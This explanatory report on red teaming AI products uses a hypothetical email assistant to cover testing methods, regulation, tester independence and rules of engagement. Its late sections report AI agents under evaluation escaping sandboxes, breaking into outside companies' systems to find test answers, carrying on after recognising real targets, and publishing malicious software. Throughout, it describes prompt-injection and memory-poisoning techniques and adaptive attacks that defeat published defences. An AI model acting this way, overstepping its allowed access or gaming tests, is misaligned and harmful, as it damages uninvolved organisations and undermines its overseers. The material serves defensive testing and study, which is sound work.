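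Tests of a finished product are more realistic but harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says each step from model to system to several interacting agents adds sources of variance. If the email assistant leaks more often than expected from the supplier's figures, the cause could be the company's standing instructions, the mail program or a weak filter. The engineers could narrow down the cause by running the same inputs against the model alone and against the complete assistant.

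After an update, they can run a *regression test*, which repeats earlier attacks to see whether repaired faults have returned. A small regression test can't detect a modest change in the average. If the leak rate doubled from 0.5 to 1 per cent, the company would need about 4,700 runs on each version, even if all runs were independent, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise in an attack's success rate from 40 to 80 per cent would take only about 25 runs on each version. The test should therefore include some attacks that work part of the time, as well as those that exploited faults the engineers have fixed.

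### From single prompts to the whole system

The Japanese guide recommends a first red team exercise before release. It also advises the team to analyse risks from the planning phase, so that late findings don't force engineers to rebuild the product. It recommends carrying out the attacks in a particular order.

The team starts with single prompts, ignoring the product's purpose. It might try role play, or tell the model to begin its answer with certain words, to learn which tricks work. Next, it decides what model output would do damage in this product and works backwards to an input that should produce it. Finally, the team enters the whole series of inputs into the complete system and checks whether the damage occurs.

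With the email assistant, the first round might show that the model ignores role play but often obeys text that looks like a forwarded message from a manager. The mail program sends a file whenever the model issues a command with a file name and an address, so the team writes a fake forwarded message meant to produce such a command. In the last round, the team sends this message to the complete assistant to see whether the outgoing filter stops the file.

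This order saves work because many attack plans begin with the same trick for overriding the standing instructions. It also makes failures easier to locate. A hostile message has to get past the checks on incoming text, make the model produce something harmful, and get that output past the checks on outgoing text. A team that has tested the model separately can more easily tell which of these defences worked.

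The drawback is that the team may grow attached to its clever prompts. The guide reduces this danger by having the team write risk scenarios before trying any prompts, but the order of its steps still suits adversarial testing better than it suits the payroll exercise.

### Choosing the testers

Testers' employers can influence what the testers find and whether anyone acts on it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming generative AI, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. Eleven participants said red teaming often began only after developers had built the software, and four said it started just before release.

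Acting on a finding about the basic design takes a lot of work by then, and some managers didn't welcome such findings. A red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the defenders win. Another team got into the system behind a weather forecasting product and paused its sensors. A member of that team said the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

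More than half of the participants had less than a year's experience, and the researchers found them through social networks and referrals. The study is therefore good evidence that such pressure exists but not of how common it is.

**Product engineers** are the cheapest testers and know the assistant best. They can run three thousand prompts overnight and fix a leak in the morning. But they are the least independent, and they tend to test for the failures they thought of while building the product. An interviewee similarly found that red teamers who worked closely with developers were less creative, because they knew how the developers had trained the model and looked for bugs from that angle.

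**An internal red team** works outside the product team. It can read confidential documents and repeat an attack a year later. However, it has the same employer as the engineers and may have little standing. Ren and colleagues report that in one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. The Japanese guide says that whoever plans the attacks must be independent of the manager responsible for the product. At the email company, the product manager wants to launch, so the red team could report instead to the finance director, who wants to know about the payroll file.

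**Security contractors** have no stake in the launch date and bring techniques from other clients. The contractors in the interviews described their job as simulating hostile hackers, while company employees talked more about evaluating how systems and users responded. Contractors therefore suit the payroll exercise, but they could overlook a harmful reply that doesn't involve a break-in. They also need time to learn how the company works, and they have a reason to be tactful because they hope for further business. The Japanese guide recommends a contract that covers confidential information, forbids subcontracting and allows audits where necessary.

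**Subject experts** recognise failures that other testers would miss, which also makes them good graders. They are less reliable judges of how people use a model. One interviewee worked on a therapy chatbot that used psychologists' standard questionnaires. He saw nothing wrong with the questionnaires themselves, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI presented them. An expert's independence depends mostly on who pays her and whether she is allowed to publish.

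**Government institutes** have no product to sell and no stake in the developer's profits, but they often need the developer's cooperation to get access. They can sometimes draw on classified knowledge, for instance about weapons. OpenAI names the US and UK institutes among its outside testers in its answers to the Future of Life Institute. The institutes concentrate on the most capable models, so the email company can't expect one to test its assistant.

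**Public crowds** produce a greater variety of attacks than any team could. Zou and colleagues ran what was then the largest public contest of attacks on AI agents, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Entrants competed for more than $170,000 in prizes by trying to make agents built on 22 leading models break their rules in 44 realistic settings. They submitted about 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

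This is a success rate of about 3 per cent, but it is a poor estimate of any one agent's weakness, because contestants concentrate on whatever wins prizes and can reuse a trick that has worked. The researchers also built a benchmark from attacks that had already worked, and its prompt injections succeeded 100 per cent of the time against leading agents of the day. Given how the attacks were chosen, this figure shows that the agents had serious weaknesses, but not how often a typical attack would succeed.

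Contest participants don't answer to the product team, but the prize rules influence what they look for. A contest is also unsuitable for a confidential product and reveals little about accidents in ordinary use. Schwartz and colleagues recommend pairing red teaming, which identifies failures, with field testing, which shows how common they are in regular use.

**Automated tools** can repeat an attack exactly, any number of times. The simplest kind that the Japanese guide describes runs through a stored list of known attacks. It does this efficiently, but many of the successes it reports are false, and it can't devise an attack for a particular product. An AI agent with an objective can write its own attacks, sometimes ones that experts hadn't considered, but it takes skill to set up.

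Of the 15 red teamers interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the tools available. Some of their complaints may be out of date. The study appeared in 2025, and models trained to attack, like the one OpenAI built for its browser agent, have since found strategies that people missed. Automation doesn't make a test independent, because whoever chooses the tool's targets and grader can make the results look better or worse.

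A practical arrangement would be for the email company's engineers to run the automated tests, someone from finance to check the grader's decisions, and hired contractors to play the thieves.

### What the testers can see

An independent tester still needs enough access to answer the question. A tester with access only to outputs sends inputs and reads the replies, as a customer would. This is one form of *black-box* testing, in which testers have no prior knowledge of the system's internal structure. It shows what an outsider could achieve. But if the model refuses to write a fraudulent letter, the tester can't always tell whether it is able to write one.

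Testers can often find out what a model could do if its refusals and filters failed by using a version without some or all of its safeguards. They can also test with and without the safeguards to measure how much protection these provide, as in the tests of Opus 4.8's browser agent. Results without safeguards are useful for planning but don't describe the product that customers get.

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. With a copy of them, testers can run the model on their own computers, calculate attacks directly, retrain it to stop refusing, or study its inner workings. They can learn what might happen if somebody stole the model or the developer let anyone download it. This is a form of *white-box* testing, in which testers know the system's internal structure.

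Most companies have more access to some parts of a product than to others. The Japanese guide says that a commercial model usually allows only black-box testing, and that the supplier's licence may limit the number of queries. The supplier's training data is usually unknown too, so a buyer will struggle to check whether the model could reveal personal information from it. The email company can still read its own filter's rules and its mail program's code.

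### What European law requires

Companies may test only what a rule requires. An expert told Ren and colleagues that he tested a government chatbot by writing prompts to see whether it would repeat terms from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. An engineer at an online retailer said her company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety, "but we'll aim to be the second least".

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

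The developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, and must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article mentions testing the model but not a named attacker, a finished product or a defending team, so systematic adversarial testing alone could probably satisfy that requirement. Developers must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. A red team exercise against their own network would be a good way to check this, although the article doesn't require one.

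The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security lists examples of suitable methods:

- sets of questions and answers, practical tasks and benchmarks
- red teaming and other adversarial testing
- uplift studies with human participants
- simulations, and experiments on models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw
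- stand-in tests for subjects where the real material is classified

A developer can choose among these methods, so a buyer can't infer from a developer's signature on the Code that anyone emulated a threat actor. Signatories are also expected to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already assessed as safe enough or the developer has searched for evaluators and can't find any.

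None of these rules requires anyone to test the email assistant. The duty under Article 55 stays with the model's developer unless the email company substantially changes the model. The company isn't entitled to the results either, because the developer must describe its adversarial testing in its documentation for regulators but not in its documentation for business customers. A buyer who wants the details should ask for them in the contract.

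### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside testers have often seen a model only shortly before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models got into outside organisations' systems.

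By December, both companies had begun, but OpenAI's programme was narrower than Altman's promise.

An open letter with more than 100 signatories had set out what would make such evaluations credible. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. It also says that laboratories should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their payment depend on the findings.

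Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, fits these conditions poorly because Anthropic pays it directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates leading AI models, had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. METR is a more convincing choice, though "employee-like" is Anthropic's own description of the access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

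OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
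- Goodfire will study the models' inner workings. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

The terms give Apollo much less access than an employee has. Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may speak only to authorised staff whom OpenAI selects, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She considers employee interviews important because they reveal an evaluator's blind spots.

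OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon.

The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers can then allow for the gaps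 Apollo knows about, but not for evidence it never learned about.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. The published terms support his conclusion. It is too early to judge the assessors' work. Transluce announced its six-week assessment on 13 November and Apollo announced its four-month assessment on 16 November, so neither could have finished by early December.

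Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Most of this work is neither ordinary adversarial testing nor objectives-based red teaming. One such claim, in the OpenAI pilot, is that strong evaluations and red teaming don't get the models to undermine their developers' control. Evaluators can check this with adversarial tests, but they can also examine training records for signs that the developer rewarded the behaviour, which a customer testing the finished model couldn't do.

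## Testing the live product

Once the assistant is in daily use, the email company can attack it in real mailboxes, among staff who have got used to it. Some of its defences and weaknesses exist only in those conditions.

Engineers call the live product *production*. They usually keep a copy for tests, called *staging*, and the two tend to become different over time. Suppose the outgoing filter keeps blocking genuine invoices, so an engineer relaxes it in production without telling anybody. Staging still has the strict filter, so every test there passes and none of them shows that the filter in production is now weaker.

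Other differences are deliberate. The live product may use *routing*, which means choosing a model for each request, and send short emails to a cheaper model than the one the testers attacked. The live assistant may also have six months of stored memories, such as a note that the clerk always copies in the auditor. An attacker who plants a false note there could influence many later replies. The assistant's permissions have probably grown too, since people ask for access more often than they give it up. Rehearsals may also miss limits on how many messages an outsider can send, as Block's team found in Operation Pale Fire.

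People also behave differently in live use than in testing. A tester reads every draft before approving it, but a clerk who has already approved forty good drafts that morning may approve the next one without reading it.

The set-up around a model can greatly change its behaviour. After its models attacked another company during a test in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often they would compromise infrastructure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this tendency can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standing instructions and production harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. OpenAI measured this in an evaluation, not in the live product, so it is only indirect evidence about production. It is still a good reason to distrust any rate measured without the production set-up.

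### Which tests belong in production

The payroll exercise needs the live product more than the leak count does, because it partly tests whether anybody notices, and the defending team usually watches only the real mailboxes.

Adversarial testers should run their thousands of inputs on a copy of the product, where they can reset the mailbox each time without slowing anyone's mail. But a small set is worth running in production after each update. The company could create accounts for two fictitious employees, give them ordinary permissions, and send the test messages only between them.

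Some checks need only one attempt because the part under test gives the same answer every time. For example, a single message with an invented bank number can show whether the filter for bank details is working. Attacks on the model need repeats. Ten single checks and four attacks repeated 25 times each come to 110 messages, which the testers can spread over a night. If the filter stops the bank number in staging but not in production, the engineers will know by morning that the two environments no longer match.

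### Four places to test

| Place | What it reveals | What it risks | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy, with no route to other systems | Whether an attack can work at all, including one that deletes or corrupts data | Little, as long as the isolation holds. The settings may differ from the live ones | For thousands of repeats, destructive attacks, and AI agents that attack by themselves |
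| Staging | Whether the model, filters and tools work together | Damage to any service or real data that staging shares with production | Before each release, and to rehearse a live exercise |
| Production with test accounts | Which filters, routing, permissions and limits are in force | Extra load, false alarms, and test material in the assistant's memory | After each update, and to confirm an attack that worked in staging |
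| Production without warning to the defenders | Whether real staff fall for the attack, and whether the defending team notices | Outages, exposure of real data, and a drastic response from defenders who think the attack is real | When cheaper tests have stopped finding obvious faults and somebody senior can halt the exercise |

A company can run different parts of the test in different environments. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises the team to settle a general policy while planning, then choose an environment for each component and attack scenario. The email company could send false invoices to the live assistant but use an isolated copy to test an attack that wipes mailboxes.

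Under the institute's guide, the team also lists *access points*, the places from which an attack can start. An attack over the internet normally implies an outsider with no inside knowledge. One from the office could come from an employee or from an outsider who has got past the firewall. One from inside the data centre could come from an administrator or from somebody who has broken into the building. In the payroll exercise, the false invoice arrives over the internet, while the login the team receives after three weeks puts it in the position of an employee. The report should record the access point for each finding, because a theft that requires access to the office is a different problem from one that requires only an email address.

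The team must also decide how far to take each attack. It can stop once an attack looks possible, collect evidence that it would probably succeed, or carry it out. This choice matters most in production. For instance, the team could show that the assistant will accept a new bank account for a supplier and stop before anyone pays into it.

If live testing is too difficult, the guide suggests using staging or a development environment, but warns that results may differ from those in production. It also suggests asking for temporary changes to monitoring, such as suppressing alerts, because an attack can fill the logs with warnings. These changes are sensible for adversarial testing, but they would defeat the purpose of an exercise that tests the defenders.

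### The dispute over attacking live systems

The main reason to keep hostile tests off live systems is that they can harm people who never agreed to them. The Japanese guide warns that attacks can overload a service and interfere with its defences. If the product learns from its users, hostile inputs may make it worse for everyone, so the team should find out beforehand how fully it can restore the system.

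European financial regulators require some live tests despite such risks. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the European Union's law on how financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks. It requires the most important firms to undergo *threat-led penetration testing*, in which testers use intelligence about real attackers to attack a firm's critical live systems. Despite the name, this is objectives-based red teaming. The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which follows the method of TIBER-EU, an existing European framework for such tests. According to Blaze Infosec's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing for DORA*, TIBER-EU was updated in February 2025 to match the new rules.

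The Commission acknowledges that a live test can crash systems or lose, alter or disclose data. It accepts these risks because ordinary penetration tests often examine a single system and don't cover an attack on a whole firm, including its people and procedures. It also wants tests kept secret, since staff who knew about one would probably be more alert than usual.

The firms it covers include systemically important banks, central securities depositories, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can excuse a firm if its risks don't justify a test. According to Copla's *DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing (TLPT) Requirements*, tests take place at least every three years, though the authority may adjust the frequency (Penetrify, 2026).

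Each test covers functions that are critical or important to the firm, and can include outside technology suppliers. The firm chooses at least three scenarios with different attackers and methods. The attack phase lasts at least twelve weeks, twice as long as the payroll exercise. If the testers get stuck, the firm can give them information or access, known in the rules as a "leg-up". The email company's plan to provide a login is similar.

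| Role | What they do | At the email company |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | Manages the test in secret and can suspend it | The finance director and one senior engineer |
| Blue team | Defends the firm without knowing about the test | The defending team |
| Threat intelligence provider | Studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios; always comes from outside the firm | A hired analyst |
| Testers | Carry out the attack and report progress at least weekly | The contractors who play the thieves |
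| Test managers at the authority | Check the plans and follow every phase | Nobody |

The testers may be employees, but the law requires significant banks to use external testers, according to *DORA*, a page by the Austrian financial regulator FMA. Other firms that use their own staff must hire external testers for every third test.

After the attack phase, the control team tells the defenders what happened. Within ten weeks, attackers and defenders replay their actions together. They can also try things there was no time for earlier. The rules call this "purple teaming" because red (the attackers) and blue (the defenders) work together.

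DORA settles the dispute in favour of live testing only for firms like those it covers. The Commission restricts the tests because they are complex and risky, and it requires safeguards that few other companies have. For example, external testers must carry insurance and provide at least five references. The control team must also consider the damage defenders could do, since they might shut down a critical service to stop an attack they believe is real. No authority checks the email company's plans, so it should start with test accounts and attack without warning only once it has a control team.

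It is hard to tell whether any of these tests has yet attacked an AI system, partly because testers need permission to disclose results. The closest evidence is the review that Sinha and colleagues cite. It found no attacks on AI components in the security papers, but it appeared before DORA's detailed rules took effect on 8 July 2025.

The new rules have also had little time to produce results. A bank that received its notice on the first day could take six months to settle the scope. Threat intelligence typically takes about four weeks, the attack at least twelve, the replay up to ten, and the summary up to eight. Including the scoping, this adds up to about 60 weeks, not counting approvals, so the bank might have finished in September 2026 or later.

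The method allows a bank to include AI. The scope is set by function rather than technology, so an assistant that helps to approve payments could well be covered. One of the scenarios may also be forward-looking, with an invented threat instead of a known attacker, so a bank could test prompt injection even without reports of criminals using it. But if the assistant's model changes every few months, a bank that runs this test every three years would also need small live probes in between.

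### Rules of engagement for the email assistant

*Rules of engagement* are a written agreement on what a red team may attack, how, when it must stop and who is told. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt this practice from computer security because it makes both sides accountable. For the payroll exercise, the agreement could read as follows.

> The managing director, the model's supplier, the mail host and the provider of the outgoing filter authorise the exercise in writing, and the team may not attack a system until its owner has signed. The finance director and one senior engineer outside the defending team know about the exercise and act as contacts, and one of them answers the telephone at all hours. The team may attack the assistant, the company's mail system and the finance staff, by email or telephone. It may not contact staff at home, pose as the police or use any password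 it finds to another company's system. It may take only the file of invented employees. If it comes across real personal data, it notes the location, makes no copy and tells the contact the same day. It sends at most 100 emails a day, and none on the day the company pays salaries. The team stops at once if real data leaves the company, if the assistant writes to a real customer or supplier, if mail runs more than ten minutes late, or if the contact gives the code word. It resumes only when the contact and the owner of the affected system agree. If the defenders are about to call the police or shut down the mail, the contact tells them it is a test. The team telephones the contact immediately if it sees signs of a real intruder, and it reports any fault that outsiders could already use on the day it finds it. Every program the team plants must be unable to run outside the company's network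 and must stop working on the last day. The team then removes its programs, emails, calendar entries and anything it has added to the assistant's memory. It lists the passwords it learned, so that the company can change them, and deletes its own copies. The contact checks the clean-up against the logs.

The company has to ask several owners for permission because it controls only part of its product. The Japanese guide tells teams to comply with outside suppliers' terms of use and to avoid flooding a shared commercial service with queries. Asking also makes it less likely that a supplier will see a stream of hostile prompts and suspend the company's account, which would stop the assistant working for everybody. But each person who knows about the exercise could accidentally tell the defenders, so the company should ask each supplier for one named contact and refer to the exercise by a code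 name, as the DORA rules recommend.

Permission is a bigger issue when the product belongs to someone else. eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, citing WIRED, reports that contractors for Meta used dummy accounts to pose as minors and question rivals' live chatbots about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders. Meta described this as safety benchmarking. The rules of engagement above would forbid such testing unless the chatbots' owners had agreed to it, even if the results were useful.

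Some of the rules make the exercise less realistic. Real thieves might well choose payday, when the clerk is busiest, but the extra realism probably isn't worth the risk of paying 900 people late. The company could try the payday attack on a staging copy instead, but it wouldn't learn how a hurried clerk would respond.

The assistant's memory makes the clean-up harder than with ordinary software. Suppose a false invoice from the team led the assistant to store a note that the auditor has a new address. Deleting the invoice leaves the note in place, and the assistant might later send a real file to that address. The team should compare the memory with a copy from before the exercise. It should also keep control of every outside address it used until the company has finished checking.

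### Reports from outsiders

A red team leaves after six weeks, but outsiders can keep looking for faults as long as the product exists. A *bug bounty* pays them for reporting faults that qualify under published rules. *Vulnerability disclosure* is the wider practice of reporting faults to whoever can fix them, with or without a reward. In *coordinated* disclosure, the finder and the supplier agree on when to publish the fault, so that the supplier has time to fix it.

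Brunner and colleagues list reward programmes and feedback on jailbreaks among the ways a red team works with the public. They also mention bias bounties, which reward people for finding cases where a model treats people unfairly. The email company could invite reports about its assistant, as long as it tells people which accounts they may attack and promises not to sue those who follow the rules.

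The usual process of fixing a fault and then publishing the details suits AI models poorly. An engineer can often correct ordinary software with a small change, but prompt injection has no complete repair, and a model that anyone can download can't be recalled. Sinha and colleagues suggest that such faults may need longer delays before publication and coordination among more parties. They also recommend treating a persistent weakness as a class and each working attack as a separate fault within it. The email company could then pay someone who finds a new way to hide text in an invoice without paying everyone who reports that prompt injection exists.

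A company can't measure test coverage from bug bounty reports, however many it receives. It doesn't know how many people tried, which attacks they used or how often they failed, so it can't calculate an attack success rate. If reports fall from twelve in January to four in June, the product may have improved, or the bounty hunters may have moved to a programme that pays better.

The overlap between hunters' reports can be used to estimate how many faults remain undiscovered. If one hunter finds ten faults, another finds eight, and four are the same, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4, or 20. They have found 14 different faults between them, which would leave six. But the formula assumes that the hunters search independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. Both will probably find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves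 out faults that nobody is looking for, perhaps because the programme doesn't pay for them.

### Test agents that reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents under test broke into the live systems of companies that hadn't agreed to be tested. The agents were undergoing *capability evaluations*, in which developers measure how well a model can attack computers, usually with its normal safeguards off. Unlike companies in an authorised production test, those affected had signed no rules of engagement and had no contact to telephone. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about the risks of a DORA test, but they show how an isolated copy can fail.

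In July, OpenAI was running a very difficult evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) explained that the test environment had no direct internet access, but models could install software through an internal service that was connected to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to get out of the test environment. They then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

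The boundary therefore failed at a service that connected the two sides. OpenAI also missed some early warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't know how significant this was.

The tasks also contributed to the incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks before it, but those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent with no approved way to give up on a task may keep looking for unacceptable ways to solve it.

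OpenAI has since separated its test environments more thoroughly, so that breaking one component should no longer give access to the internet. It now requires automated systems to monitor its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI has also written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

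OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

Anthropic then checked its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to three organisations. The test environments belonged to Irregular, a company that builds and runs such tests for AI developers. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines had live access and there was no boundary for the models to break through.

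The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real in all four of its runs and continued. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model attacked one company's application but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

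Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models act as their developers intend. The false instructions support this view for the research model, but less so for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that the system belonged to a real company. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions and might never have known about them without the review.

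Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the attacks. It promised to monitor test records more widely and check its vendors more strictly, and said that clearly stating which systems were in scope might have prevented the attacks. In a larger review, Anthropic later found four incidents in total, all in evaluations built by the same partner, and no others as severe.

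Irregular's tests affected other developers too. Willison (2026) quotes a CNN report in which Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for letting Meta's Muse Spark model reach the internet, where it exploited a flaw in another company's system. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists OpenAI among the developers whose models got out during Irregular's tests, although OpenAI itself ran the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

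Google's case became public in September. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, again attributes it to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Gemini guessed one password and found the other login details in public records. Google said that Gemini had stopped itself each time before doing further damage, and that the company didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. This description is generous, because the checks took effect only after Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

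Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side, but The Record notes that the company's published findings omit the total number of incidents. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company still considers internet access necessary for a full test of what models can do. This view has some merit, since real attackers use the internet and a closed test may underestimate them.

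But deliberately giving a model internet access is still risky. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had been given such access and took unauthorised actions on live systems. Testers who allow access still need to limit which addresses a model can reach.

The same applies if the email company's contractors use an AI agent to play the thieves. Telling the agent to stay within the rules of engagement isn't enough, because it may misunderstand or ignore them. The contractors should restrict its network connection to the agreed targets and, before it starts, check from the agent's machine that they can't reach anything else.

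## Reading the results and acting on them

Suppose the email company has finished both tests. It has a table showing 30 violations in 6,000 runs and an account of how the contractors got the payroll file by phoning the clerk. The managing director asks whether the assistant is safe. The company can't answer that from either document, so it has to work out what it can conclude from each.

### What each result supports

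A violation rate describes how a specific version of the product responded to a specific set of attacks. The email company's 0.5 per cent applies only to its 240 inputs and the settings it recorded.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, report how often attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in several tests. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections and other attacks. When the researchers replayed attacks that people had written for a public contest in 2025, none worked on GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same kind of scenario, fewer than 4 per cent succeeded. The researchers had also kept some tasks and especially strong attacks out of training. On these, attacks succeeded between 11 and just under 50 per cent of the time, though grading errors may explain some of the successes. A buyer who saw only the contest result would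 think the model much safer than a buyer who saw only the results for the tasks and attacks kept out of training.

An attack's success rate also depends on the attackers' knowledge and skill. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker seldom does. The researchers therefore call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single message. That is fair given how much the contestants knew, but less so given their skill, because the average includes many beginners.

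When a red team reaches its goal, it proves that at least one route to that goal existed at the time of the test. OpenAI gave GPT-Red three objectives against a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office, along with a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red reached all three. For example, it got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50 with a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. This shows that the agent had the weakness, but not how often the trick works, how many other routes there are, or whether an attacker without the simulation would have found this one.

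Testers' failure to reach a goal shows little unless the report states their effort, skill and access. For example, in the first campaign of Operation Pale Fire, Block's red team sent about 50 calendar invitations a day for about five days, and no computer fetched the team's program. No successes in about 250 attempts would normally imply a success rate below about 1.2 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which looks like a good result for the goose agent.

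But an invitation tested goose only if the recipient's agent read it, and Block hasn't published how many did. If ten did, the limit rises to about 26 per cent, and if three did, to about 63 per cent. If none did, the campaign provides no evidence about goose's resistance. Even ten reads wouldn't have been ten trials of the same system, because employees used different models and the calendar extension changed during the campaign.

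A red team can avoid this problem by counting every stage. For the payroll exercise, the report should give how many emails the team sent, how many reached a mailbox, how many the assistant read, and how many it obeyed. If the team sent 60 emails and the spam filter stopped 58, the company has mostly tested its spam filter, because at most two emails could have reached the assistant.

Automated attacks can fail in the same uninformative way. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defence against prompt injection, describes an attempt to test it with a program that learns from its partial successes. Against most combinations of model and defence, the program had no success to learn from, so it couldn't improve. The researchers did not count this as evidence that the defence works against adaptive attackers.

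### Low rates and attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how misleading a low attack success rate from a fixed set of attacks can be. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

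The defences rely on four ideas. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the wording of the prompt. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor screen text with a separate detector. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what its tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the planted text, and MELON raises an alarm. In one successful attack, the attackers told the model to ignore the planted instructions if it was only summarising a file, so the agent misbehaved in the real run but not in the check. With full knowledge of how MELON works, the attackers succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

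Nasr and colleagues tested the defences of tool-using agents mainly with an automated search, in which a language model kept improving its most promising attacks for up to 800 tries. The table compares this search with one standard attack text from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests whether planted text can divert an agent from its user's task.

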